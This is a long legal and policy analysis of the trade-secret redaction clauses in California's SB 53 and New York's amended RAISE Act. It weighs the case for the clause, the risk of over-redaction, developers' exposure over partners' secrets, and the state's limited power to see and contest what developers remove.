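SB 1047 is another reason to doubt that the clause was decisive. That bill also would have allowed companies to redact trade secrets, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Permission to redact may have been necessary for a publication requirement to become law, but it wasn't enough. SB 1047 also would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, so a compromise on trade secrets could have kept them from the public without keeping them from the state.

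The main argument for the trade-secret ground is political, but it shows only that companies wanted the protection, not that they needed it. Bommasani and colleagues think developers could publish far more at little or no commercial cost. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about mitigations. Bommasani and colleagues advise developers to publish whatever competitors already know, and suggest that more sensitive commercial information could go to the government if the government can keep it secure.

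Anthropic's endorsement is also evidence against the idea that safety testing involves many valuable secrets. Anthropic wrote that the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and that sharing its safety research "strengthens rather than weakens our work". But a company that shares research voluntarily can choose what to leave out.

### What the developer knows

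The developer ran the tests and built the defences, so it should be able to tell which details are sensitive. Bommasani and colleagues agree that AI companies have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". But they treat this as a reason for companies to share the information with policymakers and outside experts, and warn that developers cannot fully understand the technology's risks on their own.

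The argument from knowledge is most convincing for cybersecurity. A company knows the layout of its own network, and it would be the first to suffer if a thief used a published detail to steal its model weights. The argument is less convincing for national security, because a company may not know that one of its tests resembles a plot that an intelligence agency is following.

The developer knows best which trade secrets it has kept confidential and what they cost to produce, but it also has a motive to claim too much. Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies told the public that the science was uncertain, even though their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They knew more than anyone else about the danger, but that did not make them good judges of what to disclose.

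There is also a practical reason to let the developer decide first, since requiring an official to approve every redaction in advance could delay a model's release. This reason applies equally to every ground for redaction. It does not explain why nobody should check the decision afterwards, and supporters rely mainly on the public to do that.

### Gaps that outsiders can see

Wiener's office contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. In *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release, the office conceded that SB 53's disclosures are "more high level" but noted that anyone can read them. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms, especially when the government has few resources.

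The redaction note extends this idea to information that the public cannot read. Suppose a developer removes its capability threshold for biological weapons and writes in the note that the threshold is a trade secret. If its competitors all publish their thresholds in their frameworks, a researcher can ask what advantage the developer gains by hiding its own. The developer would then have to restore the number, defend the redaction or put up with the criticism. The missing threshold matters because, as the Assembly committee pointed out in July, outside experts can test a model against a published threshold to see whether the developer's report is accurate.

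The note also makes it harder for a developer to publish less without being noticed, because a developer that starts redacting something it used to publish will normally have to say so. Anthropic made a similar point about the law shortly before SB 53 took effect, writing that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified.

Unusually, this argument supports the trade-secret ground better than the security grounds. Outsiders can often find out whether competitors already know something, but they can rarely tell whether a redacted sentence would help someone build a weapon, because they can't read it. They can learn from a note that something was redacted for security, but they mostly have to take that reason on trust.

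Public pressure is also a weak form of verification, since neither law requires a developer to answer questions about its notes. Bommasani and colleagues thought transparency would often need independent checks to support it. In July the Assembly committee agreed, comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The proposed auditors would have had access to everything a developer produced to comply with the act, presumably including the unredacted text. Lawmakers dropped the audits in September, which removed much of the "verify" half of the working group's "trust but verify" formula. The case for the clause would be much stronger if the audits had survived.

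### A light process for a fast-moving field

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the tests in SB 1047 "would be too rigid" and would quickly go out of date. The company had also argued in a July blog post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025), that evaluation methods become outdated within months. This argument against prescribing tests also applies to redaction. An official list of the details that developers may remove would soon be obsolete, whereas the word "necessary" can apply to a test that nobody has invented yet.

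The state also has few people to do the work. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for its duties under the bill, at a cost of about $2 million a year, and had no spare money for them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Its estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final bill assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. The department expected some help from outside consultants, but the staff would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, few of whom could have judged whether a paragraph about virology was dangerous.

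Still, the number of documents is small. Wiener's office stressed that the bill applied to only a few well-resourced companies. If ten companies each released six models a year, they would publish sixty transparency reports and perhaps ten frameworks, or fewer than two documents a week. A shortage of staff is a good reason not to approve every redaction in advance, but the state could still examine those that drew complaints.

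The speed of the field weakens the case for lasting trade-secret redactions. If testing methods go out of date within months, a secret method should lose most of its commercial value just as quickly. Redacting it might then be unnecessary within a year, while a recipe for a pathogen would still be just as dangerous. A developer that publishes a new version of its framework has to show that each redaction is still necessary, but neither law explicitly requires it to restore the redacted text in an old transparency report.

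## The case that the clause invites over-redaction

Critics of the clause expect companies to redact more than they should. Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, makes the fullest version of this argument in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, a 2025 article for the legal website Lawfare. He accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law should protect them, but he objects to how far the protection goes.

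The article appeared two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53 and addressed bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they then stood. Hattingh wrote that all four required developers to describe and justify their redactions. This was wrong about New York, where the bill the legislature had passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained no such duty. But the final laws kept the feature Hattingh criticised most, a trade-secret exemption with no exceptions. After both governors had signed, Hattingh wrote in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) that this exemption "creates a new set of problems".

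He claims that even a valid trade-secret redaction may remove what the public needs to judge a risk. He also claims that companies will redact information that probably isn't a trade secret, because they can argue that it is.

### Valid redactions that hide a risk

Hattingh points out that the definition of a trade secret is so broad that it could cover knowledge of which methods do not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability. Testing procedures, which safety documents are supposed to explain, can easily qualify too. When the public needs to know something that is also a trade secret, the clause always lets the company withhold it.

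Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a highly efficient testing procedure, which a competitor could reverse-engineer from its basic premise alone. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply fully with the law. It would have to summarise the test's results in its transparency report, but readers would learn only that the model had scored below the danger threshold on some test, and could not tell whether the low score was reassuring.

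The word "necessary" doesn't prevent this redaction, because the developer does have to remove the premise to protect its secret, and the clause doesn't take into account how badly anyone else needs to know it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a different test, under which the company removed commercially sensitive text where no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it. This test is looser than the clause in that it also covers commercially sensitive information that isn't a trade secret, but it does weigh the public's interest.

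Cases like Hattingh's would probably not arise very often. He himself wrote in 2026 that companies find it harder to claim trade secrecy for general information than for "nuts and bolts", because general information reveals less. A testing procedure whose basic premise reveals everything would be an exception.

California's lawmakers had also made Hattingh's example less realistic before the article came out. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website. Lawmakers adopted the looser final wording on 5 September 2025, according to a California State Legislature (2025) bill analysis, ten days before the article was published. Under that wording, a developer can describe a new test in such general terms that it has nothing to redact. New York's law, which requires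 a description "in detail", will make the example realistic again from January 2027.

Hattingh also says of valid redactions that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A general description of a test may not be enough, and researchers may sometimes need "deep access" to databases or even model weights. This is true, but it has little bearing on redaction. Neither law requires developers to publish their databases or weights, so these would stay secret even without the clause.

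### Doubtful claims that nobody tests

The claim about doubtful redactions is more worrying because it doesn't depend on an unusual invention. Companies usually find out for certain whether something is a trade secret only when they go to court. Until then, Hattingh writes, they have an incentive to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. With no way to test these trade secret claims, the law "ends up treating developers' redactions as presumptively valid".

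A company can over-redact without anyone lying. A manager may want to remove a paragraph because, for example, it makes the company look careless. If the manager asks the company's lawyers whether the paragraph is arguably a trade secret, they can often truthfully say yes, and they may never learn the manager's reason for asking.

Hattingh notes that companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy when pressed to publish information about fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity and the software that courts consult when sentencing offenders. These examples show how widely companies assert trade secrecy. They don't show how often those claims are unjustified, and a federal appeals court sided with Philip Morris over the cigarette ingredients.

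### What a developer gains and what it risks

Redacting a passage hides it from journalists, plaintiffs and critics as well as competitors. It may also make the developer's commitments harder to enforce. A large developer must comply with its own framework, but outsiders can hardly notice that it has broken a commitment they have never read. The developer still gets credit for publishing a safety document. Bommasani and colleagues mention a related worry among scholars about "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency without substantive improvement.

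Companies also have reason to over-redact because they can restore redacted text later but can't make a published secret confidential again. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend redacting in a close case, even if the company had nothing embarrassing to hide. The public bears most of the harm from the missing information.

The developer has to weigh this against the penalty. Under the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original RAISE Act would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Because a large developer by definition takes in more than $500 million a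 year, or about $1.4 million a day, California's maximum per violation is less than one day's revenue. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty for a bad redaction.

It is also unclear whether ten baseless redactions in one framework would count as ten violations or one. Both laws penalise the failure to publish a compliant "document", which suggests they might count as one.

A hypothetical example shows how weak the deterrent could be. Suppose a developer thinks a passage has a one in ten chance of being a trade secret, and that publishing it would cost the company $5 million if it is and nothing if it isn't. The expected cost of publishing is then $500,000. If the developer redacts the passage, it risks a fine only if the passage is not a secret, which has a nine in ten chance. At the $1 million maximum, the expected fine is therefore $900,000 multiplied by the chance that the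 attorney general sues over a bad redaction and wins. Redacting is cheaper unless that chance is above about 56%.

| Maximum fine | Where it applies | Redacting is cheaper unless the chance of a fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; New York, first violation | 56% |
| $3 million | New York, later violations | 19% |
| $10 million | Original RAISE Act, first violation | 6% |
| $30 million | Original RAISE Act, later violations | 2% |

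These percentages assume that a court always imposes the maximum. Since the penalty depends on severity, the actual fine for one unjustified redaction would probably be smaller, and the developer could tolerate a higher chance of getting caught. The percentages also depend heavily on the assumed value of the secret. Still, under the current penalties, a developer thinking only about money could sensibly redact a passage that it believes is probably not a trade secret.

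The chance of a fine depends partly on insiders. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the act to the attorney general, so an employee who noticed a baseless redaction could report it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that companies pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. To report a baseless redaction, though, an employee would need to know what the company had removed and suspect that it had no legal ground for removing it.

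### A justification with no standard

The redaction note requires developers to explain themselves in public, which ought to make doubtful claims harder to make, but Hattingh doubts that it will because there are "no specific rules for what counts as a sufficient justification". SB 53 as enacted and the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, still have no such rules.

A trade-secret claim depends on facts that only the company knows, chiefly how it guards the information and what a competitor could do with it. The legislatures could have required each note to state those facts and the developer to confirm that it had not published the information elsewhere. Because they required neither, a developer can paste one sentence about protecting trade secrets beside every redaction and argue that it has complied. That sentence is just as easy to write when the secret isn't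 real, so readers can't use it to tell which claims are valid.

A false justification for a redaction might not violate either law's ban on false statements. The bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the developer's compliance with its framework, and "Our competitors could copy this" is arguably about none of these. If a court disagreed, the broad definition of a trade secret would help the developer use the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

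A developer is allowed to redact only its own trade secrets, but Martinez (2025) notes that it might argue it must also remove a business partner's secrets to comply with trade-secret law. Martinez finds it uncertain "what justifications may suffice" and how much the developer would need to redact. A developer that fears a lawsuit from its partner has another reason to redact too much. New York's Department of Financial Services could perhaps use its rulemaking power to define a sufficient note.

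### What might restrain developers

Defenders of the clause can reply that it already forbids over-redaction. A redaction that isn't "necessary" breaks the law, however broad the definition of a trade secret. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the clause permits doubtful redactions, but a weaker one to Hattingh, who doubts that anyone will enforce the limit. The word "necessary" gives an attorney general a ground for suing but no evidence that a redaction was unnecessary. Other critics focus on the same lack of verification without discussing redaction. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) gives SB 53 the second-lowest of four ratings for accountability, partly because the law requires no independent audit.

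Reputation may be a stronger check on developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper on models that companies use in-house, makes the most optimistic case. It concludes that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead", because their published reports form a written record that regulators can use if the claims prove wrong. The paper also concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. The written record is most useful against false statements, because later events can contradict them. It is less useful against redactions, which leave no public claim to contradict, although the unredacted text should survive for five years and could embarrass the company in an investigation.

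Some developers try to earn trust by letting outsiders read their unredacted reports. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage risk and found the redactions "justified on balance" (METR 2025). It again received an unredacted version when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, favour third-party participation in general. They think that public-interest exceptions to trade secrecy, which Hattingh wants, would probably be uncertain and ineffective. But neither state requires a developer to show anyone its redactions before publishing, and the developers most tempted to over-redact are the least likely to invite a reviewer.

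Readers reward candour up to a point. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts in August 2026, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A good reputation can make readers more willing to presume this, but they still can't check it.

Heavy redaction can also attract the scrutiny that a company hoped to avoid. The law firm ZwillGen seems to have had a similar concern when it advised clients to avoid "excessive redaction" that might undercut their disclosures, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes a Georgetown University analyst as saying that the companies were "basically already doing these things" before SB 53. A sudden increase in redactions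 would therefore stand out against their earlier disclosures.

But attention to a redaction doesn't restore the removed text. Anthropic used one of its models to check the August report for over-redaction, and the resulting review criticised the complete removal of one incident. Anthropic published the criticism but kept the redaction, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Redactions would also attract less attention if every company redacted heavily, because no single document would look unusual.

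Perhaps the best reason to doubt that developers will over-redact is that they can more easily write vaguely. Another California law, AB 2013, makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data and has no trade-secret exemption that would let them redact those summaries. OpenAI responded with a short document of high-level descriptions, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). One of them says that datasets "may include or reference" material under copyright, trademark or patent protection, which readers could already have assumed.

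Under SB 53, developers can also omit information instead of redacting it. The redaction clause makes omission more attractive because it requires a note and five years of retention only for redactions. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal would have required companies to briefly identify "redactions or omissions", but neither legislature required a note for omissions. Once New York's requirement for detail takes effect, some developers may start redacting information they would previously have left out.

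## The case that the clause leaves developers exposed

Some lawyers have the opposite worry, that the right to redact is too narrow or too uncertain for a developer to rely on. Andrea Martinez makes this case in a November 2025 article for the online edition of the *American University Business Law Review*. Her main concern is information that a developer holds but does not own. The developer may break a contract by publishing too much of this information, or violate SB 53 by redacting too much.

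Trade groups had complained about this sort of uncertainty before the bill became law. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for Chamber of Progress who called it "a compliance minefield without clear standards". Law firms also disagree about how far the clause extends. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) describes the permitted redactions as "narrow", while Goodwin applies the clause to confidential filings that the clause probably does not cover.

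### Secrets that belong to someone else

Developers license data from other companies and hire outsiders to test their models, usually under non-disclosure agreements. Martinez mentions OpenAI's licensing deal with the Associated Press and its network of outside testers, who can expect to sign such agreements. An evaluator may also have its own secrets, such as unpublished test questions.

The clause protects only the developer's own trade secrets, so Martinez suggests justifying redactions of a partner's information as compliance with "any federal or state law". Whether that works probably depends on whether the information is a trade secret or is confidential only because of a contract.

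The argument is good for a partner's trade secret. A company that receives a secret in confidence generally has a duty under trade-secret law, as well as under the contract, not to disclose it without permission. The California Legislature also wrote that SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A developer licensed to use the secret has a second argument, because federal trade-secret law counts a licensee as an owner. But this argument is less reliable because neither state's law adopts the federal definition.

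The argument is weak for information that only a contract protects. A developer could say that state law requires it to honor its contracts, so breaking one would break state law. But that reading would let a company redact anything embarrassing by first signing a non-disclosure agreement that covers it. SB 53's separate exception for contracts with federal bodies also counts against the argument, because lawmakers would hardly have needed it if "any federal or state law" already covered every contract.

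Suppose a developer hires a company to test whether its model could help someone plan a biological attack. The draft transparency report might contain the following:

| Information in the draft | Why it is confidential | Can the developer redact it? | How to avoid the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's unpublished questions | They are the evaluator's trade secret | Probably, to comply with trade-secret law | Describe what the questions are about |
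| The evaluator's name | The contract forbids naming it | Probably not | Write "an outside evaluator" |
| The evaluator's fee | The contract forbids disclosing it | Probably not, unless it is a trade secret | Leave it out |
| The fact that an outsider tested the model | The contract forbids mentioning the test | Probably not | Get the evaluator's permission before signing |

Only the last row involves a real conflict, because the law requires a large developer to summarise to what extent outside evaluators took part but does not require the other three details.

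### Disclosures that the law does not compel

Non-disclosure agreements usually exempt disclosures required by law, which should resolve the conflict in the last row. Even without that exemption, courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to break the law.

Martinez points out that some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary, so the usual exception for disclosures required by law probably does not cover them. The act encourages developers to exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports and to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. It also allows a developer to amend an incident report when it learns more. A developer that volunteers a partner's secret in one of these documents can't claim that the law required the disclosure.

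The same problem can arise in a mandatory document, because the law generally requires developers to cover certain subjects without specifying the details. If a developer could have described its testing without printing the evaluator's questions, the law did not compel it to print them, so it has a weaker excuse for doing so. Martinez has identified a serious risk for careless developers, but careful ones can usually avoid it by leaving the questions out or asking the evaluator first.

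Lawmakers also removed two proposals that would have restricted developers' use of these agreements. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 bill would have prohibited contracts that stopped outside safety evaluators from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the attorney general. It would also have required developers to publish any limits they placed on what evaluators could disclose. By September, the committee noted, the bill's whistleblower protections no longer covered outside testers or auditors. SB 53 may expose developers to claims from their partners, but developers still have considerable power to restrict what those partners disclose.

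### Filings that the clause does not cover

The clause covers published documents, and Martinez thinks it does not let developers redact what they send only to the state. Goodwin says developers may redact their summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. That reading would have suited the July bill, which made the assessments of this risk public. The final text replaced those assessments with confidential summaries, and lawmakers did not extend the clause to cover them, so Martinez's reading fits the final text better.

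Martinez worries that internal risk assessments often contain a partner's data, and that giving this data to the state could breach an agreement. She cites a federal immunity for people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence. But it covers only disclosures made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it would not apply to a routine quarterly filing.

However, the developer sends the state only a summary of each assessment, and it can usually summarise the risk without including a partner's data. An incident report is also brief, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

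Instead of being redacted, these filings are exempt from public records requests and have other protections. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know" and to guard against unauthorised access.

Incident reports have weaker protection. The office or the attorney general may send these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they may send the report anyway. SB 53 does not restrict what the recipients do with it. A developer therefore has more reason to keep a partner's secrets out of an incident report than out of an internal-use summary.

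In their September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the internal-use summaries unless the state had "ironclad safeguards". This concern is reasonable, because confidentiality would not stop a thief who broke into the state's files from reading the summaries. It supports keeping dangerous details out of them, which the law already allows.

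### How much to put in the note

A developer has to describe a redaction without revealing what it removed. Suppose it can detect deception by comparing a model's answers in two languages. The note "we removed our method of comparing answers across languages" would reveal the idea to competitors. "We removed information" would protect the idea but probably not satisfy the law. "We removed part of our method for detecting deception" is a sensible compromise, provided the developer also explains why competitors could profit from the missing part.

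The description may leave out the secret, so the law never requires the more revealing note. This answers most of Chamber of Progress's objection to the notes, but the developer still has to judge how much it can safely say.

A chance to correct mistakes would have reduced this risk. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed 30 days for a developer's first unknowing violation that endangered nobody. The final law has no correction period. Allowing one for inadequate notes would have done the public little harm, since readers would have received a better explanation within weeks.

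A note explaining the redaction of a partner's secrets needs extra care if the contract forbids the developer to name the partner. The developer could write "we removed test questions that belong to another company, because trade-secret law forbids us to disclose them". The reader can then see what kind of information was removed and on what legal ground, without anyone being identified.

### Whether a note weakens the secret

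Publishing a redaction note should not undermine a company's later claim that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, because redacting the information is itself such an effort. The unredacted copy may even help the company later by showing what the company was protecting at the time.

A careless note could still cause trouble, because anything it reveals is no longer secret. The stated reason could also matter in a later lawsuit. If a developer says it redacted a testing method to protect public safety and then sues a former employee for stealing that method as a trade secret, the employee's lawyers will ask why the note did not mention trade secrecy. The developer could reply that one ground was enough, but listing both would have been safer.

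The developer also has to treat the information consistently. If it redacts a method from its framework and then explains it at a conference, it weakens both the redaction and any later trade-secret claim. Technical mistakes can be just as damaging. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy, and if the words are a partner's, the developer has exposed another company's secret.

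### How far good faith helps

In July 2025 the Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked lawmakers to punish false or misleading statements only when a developer made them intentionally, or at least recklessly. Lawmakers instead added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, which helps a developer whose note turns out to be misleading.

SB 53's good-faith exemption does not clearly help a developer that redacts too much by mistake. The exemption is in the subdivision on false statements, and the redaction clause is in a separate one, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly thought a redaction was necessary has no equivalent defence. Its good faith might reduce the penalty. But good faith would not protect a developer that published a partner's confidential information by mistake, because it generally does not excuse a breach of contract.

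### What lawyers advise

Law firms mostly advise developers to prepare. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) recommends setting up review processes to avoid publishing proprietary data by accident. ZwillGen expects legal teams to decide which parts of internal protocols or test results a developer can safely withhold. Lawyers will need help from engineers, who are more likely to know whether a sentence reveals a valuable method or one every competitor already uses.

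Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, recommends that developers keep an "objectively reasonable narrative" showing regulators and the public that they approached a problem sensibly, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The article also advises developers to document how and why they created their frameworks. Developers could extend this advice to redactions by logging the legal ground for each one, who approved it, and why removing less would not have been enough.

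The log would help the developer show that a redaction was necessary, but it could also become evidence against the developer. An entry reading "probably not a trade secret, but remove it anyway" would greatly help an attorney general challenge the redaction. Legal privilege might protect some entries, but not necessarily all of them. The log would be most useful if the developer restored any passage for which it could not write a convincing entry.

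Martinez also recommends that non-disclosure agreements allow the disclosures that SB 53 requires or permits, including the discretionary ones that standard exceptions don't cover. She suggests that developers notify partners before disclosing their information, so the partners can take precautions. These terms should be easy to include in new agreements, but changing an old one requires the partner's consent, and the partner may want something in return.

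Bradford Newman, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that contracts would also need to settle who pays for violations. ZwillGen expects the laws to influence contracts even for companies they do not directly cover. A small evaluator could therefore end up negotiating over SB 53 even though the act imposes no duties on it.

### Writing around the secret

Developers can avoid most of these problems by leaving secrets out of the document in the first place. California's requirements are general enough that a developer can usually meet them without including a partner's test questions or the layout of its own network, though it must still make sure the remaining text does not mislead.

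Writing around secrets will be harder for developers in New York if the requirement to describe matters "in detail" has much effect. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that frameworks might look no different without those two words. If he is wrong, developers may have to include partners' confidential information that the clause may not let them redact. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster expects frameworks to be more heavily redacted than transparency reports because they deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity.

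## Whether the state can see and contest what was removed

Heavy redaction would matter less if a state official could read the unredacted document and object to what was removed. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have let officials read it. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives anyone that right, so an official who suspects a developer redacted too much has to get the text some other way.

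### How the right of access disappeared

Under SB 1047, a developer would have sent California's attorney general its redacted safety protocol and provided the unredacted one on request. The bill would also have required an outside auditor to check each developer every year, with access to unredacted materials as necessary. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report and given the attorney general the full version on request. The attorney general's copies of both documents would have been exempt from public records requests.

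New York's original act had no auditors, but it let the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services ask for the protocol. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, the developer had to provide it "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A developer could therefore keep a trade secret from the public but not from the state. The text gives an effective date of 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so officials seem to have formally held this right for eight days.

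| Text | Who may read the unredacted document | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The attorney general | On request |
| SB 1047 | A yearly outside auditor | As necessary for the audit |
| Original RAISE Act | The attorney general and the homeland security division | On request, except for anything federal law requires the developer to redact |
| SB 53 | Names nobody | None |
| Amended RAISE Act | Names nobody | None, though a state office may consider making developers send it their frameworks |

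Both current laws require developers to keep the unredacted information, so the legislatures presumably expected someone to need it, though they didn't specify who.

The older rights had limits too. Hattingh pointed out in September 2025 that the bills then pending neither required an attorney general to request documents nor specified what the state could do with them. SB 1047 did list injunctions among the attorney general's remedies, and a court might have used one to make a developer restore a removed passage.

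The closest thing to an official reason for the change in California is a remark in a September 2025 Assembly committee analysis that attributes a round of amendments to "opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments soon after the bill passed, and he said he could not recall the details. His spokesperson was "unable to answer" which organisations and individuals had taken part. A request for legislative records produced letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

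These inquiries concerned the amendments in general. SB 53 was a new bill, so a right of access may have been missing from the start rather than deleted. Hattingh compared the bills in four states that month, and only California's did not let the attorney general request the unredacted text.

New York's bill probably lost the state's right to see the full text when it was rewritten to match California's law. San Francisco Public Press cites a report that Hochul sent lawmakers a draft replacing their whole bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53. OpenAI and a technology-funded political group had lobbied her to align the two laws. The same article reports that the bill's sponsors resisted and preserved its stronger accountability provisions, but the right of access did not survive. The state may have lost that right without anyone in Albany specifically deciding that it should.

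Both states agreed to receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, so they evidently don't object to holding sensitive information. This weakens one defense lawmakers could have offered for the change, that a thief might break into the state's files. An official could also avoid that risk by reading an unredacted framework at the developer's office without taking a copy.

### What the attorney general could sue over

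The New York State Senate ruled out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A researcher or competitor who suspects an unjustified redaction can complain but cannot sue under either law. Penalties apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York.

Neither law lists over-redaction as a separate violation, so the attorney general would have to show that the developer failed to publish a "compliant document" or made a materially false or misleading statement.

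A missing redaction note is the easiest failure to prove. Both laws require the note to appear in the published document, so anyone can see from the public copy that a document with a black bar and no note does not comply. A note containing only the word "redacted" is nearly as easy to challenge, although the developer could argue that the law sets no standard for how detailed the note must be.

Unjustified redactions are harder to penalise. The clause permits only necessary redactions, so a document with an unnecessary one would seem not to comply. But the developer could answer that the document only has to cover the required matters, and that the removed passage went beyond them. Suppose a company explains in its California framework, in general terms, how it sets its capability thresholds, but blacks out the figures for no good reason. The general explanation might still satisfy the duty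 to describe the company's approach.

The attorney general has the better argument, because under the developer's reading an unnecessary redaction would carry no penalty whenever the document contained more than the minimum. Under the AGORA text of SB 53, courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer's argument would be even weaker in New York, where a framework must describe thresholds "in detail" and might not comply without the figures.

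The ban on false statements may not cover a developer's false claim that competitors could copy a method. It is more useful when the note explaining a redaction misleads readers about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might write "we removed minor technical details of a test" when the passage reported that the model had exceeded a danger threshold.

Even then, the attorney general might do better to argue that the document does not comply because the note fails to describe the character of the redaction. That argument does not require proof that the falsehood was material, and the good-faith exemption would not apply to it.

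| What the developer did | Likeliest ground for a penalty | Does the attorney general need the removed text? | Does the good-faith exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked a redaction but published no note | Document not compliant | No | No |
| Wrote a note that gives no legal ground | Document not compliant, arguably | No | No |
| Removed a passage without a legal ground | Document not compliant, most clearly if the law required the passage | Usually | No |
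| Misled readers about a risk in the note | False statement, or document not compliant | Usually | Only to the false statement |
| Deleted the unredacted text within five years | None listed | It no longer exists | No |

The last row shows a surprising gap. Both laws penalise a defective document, a false statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own framework, but neither lists failure to keep the unredacted text. A developer that deleted it after a year would have broken the law, but to obtain a penalty, the attorney general would have to argue that a document that complied when published later stopped complying. Deleting the text during an investigation would be much riskier, since courts punish the destruction of evidence.

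SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide for civil penalties but not injunctions, so either state's attorney general would need another law to make a developer publish the removed text. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and California's unfair competition statute allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against a business that breaks the law repeatedly or persistently.

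### Subpoenas and employees

The attorneys general of both states can investigate suspected violations of state law and issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). This power does not come from either AI law, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. They could subpoena the unredacted text, and a trade secret claim would not normally block the subpoena, because a court can limit who reads the material.

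Courts do not usually require much evidence before an agency issues a subpoena. But the developer can challenge the demand in court, and an office with few staff is unlikely to start an investigation without a lead. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have avoided this problem by letting officials routinely ask to read every protocol. Developers would have made each redaction knowing that someone might check it. Under the present laws, a developer can reasonably expect that nobody will check its redactions unless something goes wrong.

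An employee could alert the state to an unlawful redaction. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report any violation of the act to the attorney general, and the developer may not enforce a contract that prevents them. San Francisco Public Press criticises the law for protecting warnings about danger only in narrow circumstances, most of which require that someone has already died or been injured. This limit would not apply to an employee reporting an unlawful redaction, because the act separately protects reports of violations, even when there is no danger.

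SB 53's definition of a covered employee may still exclude the people who know most about redactions. A lawyer or communications manager who prepares a framework for publication is not obviously responsible for assessing risk. An employee outside the definition would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. A company lawyer would also owe the company a duty of confidentiality. Freelancers and outside testers are not covered employees, even if they wrote the passage the developer removed.

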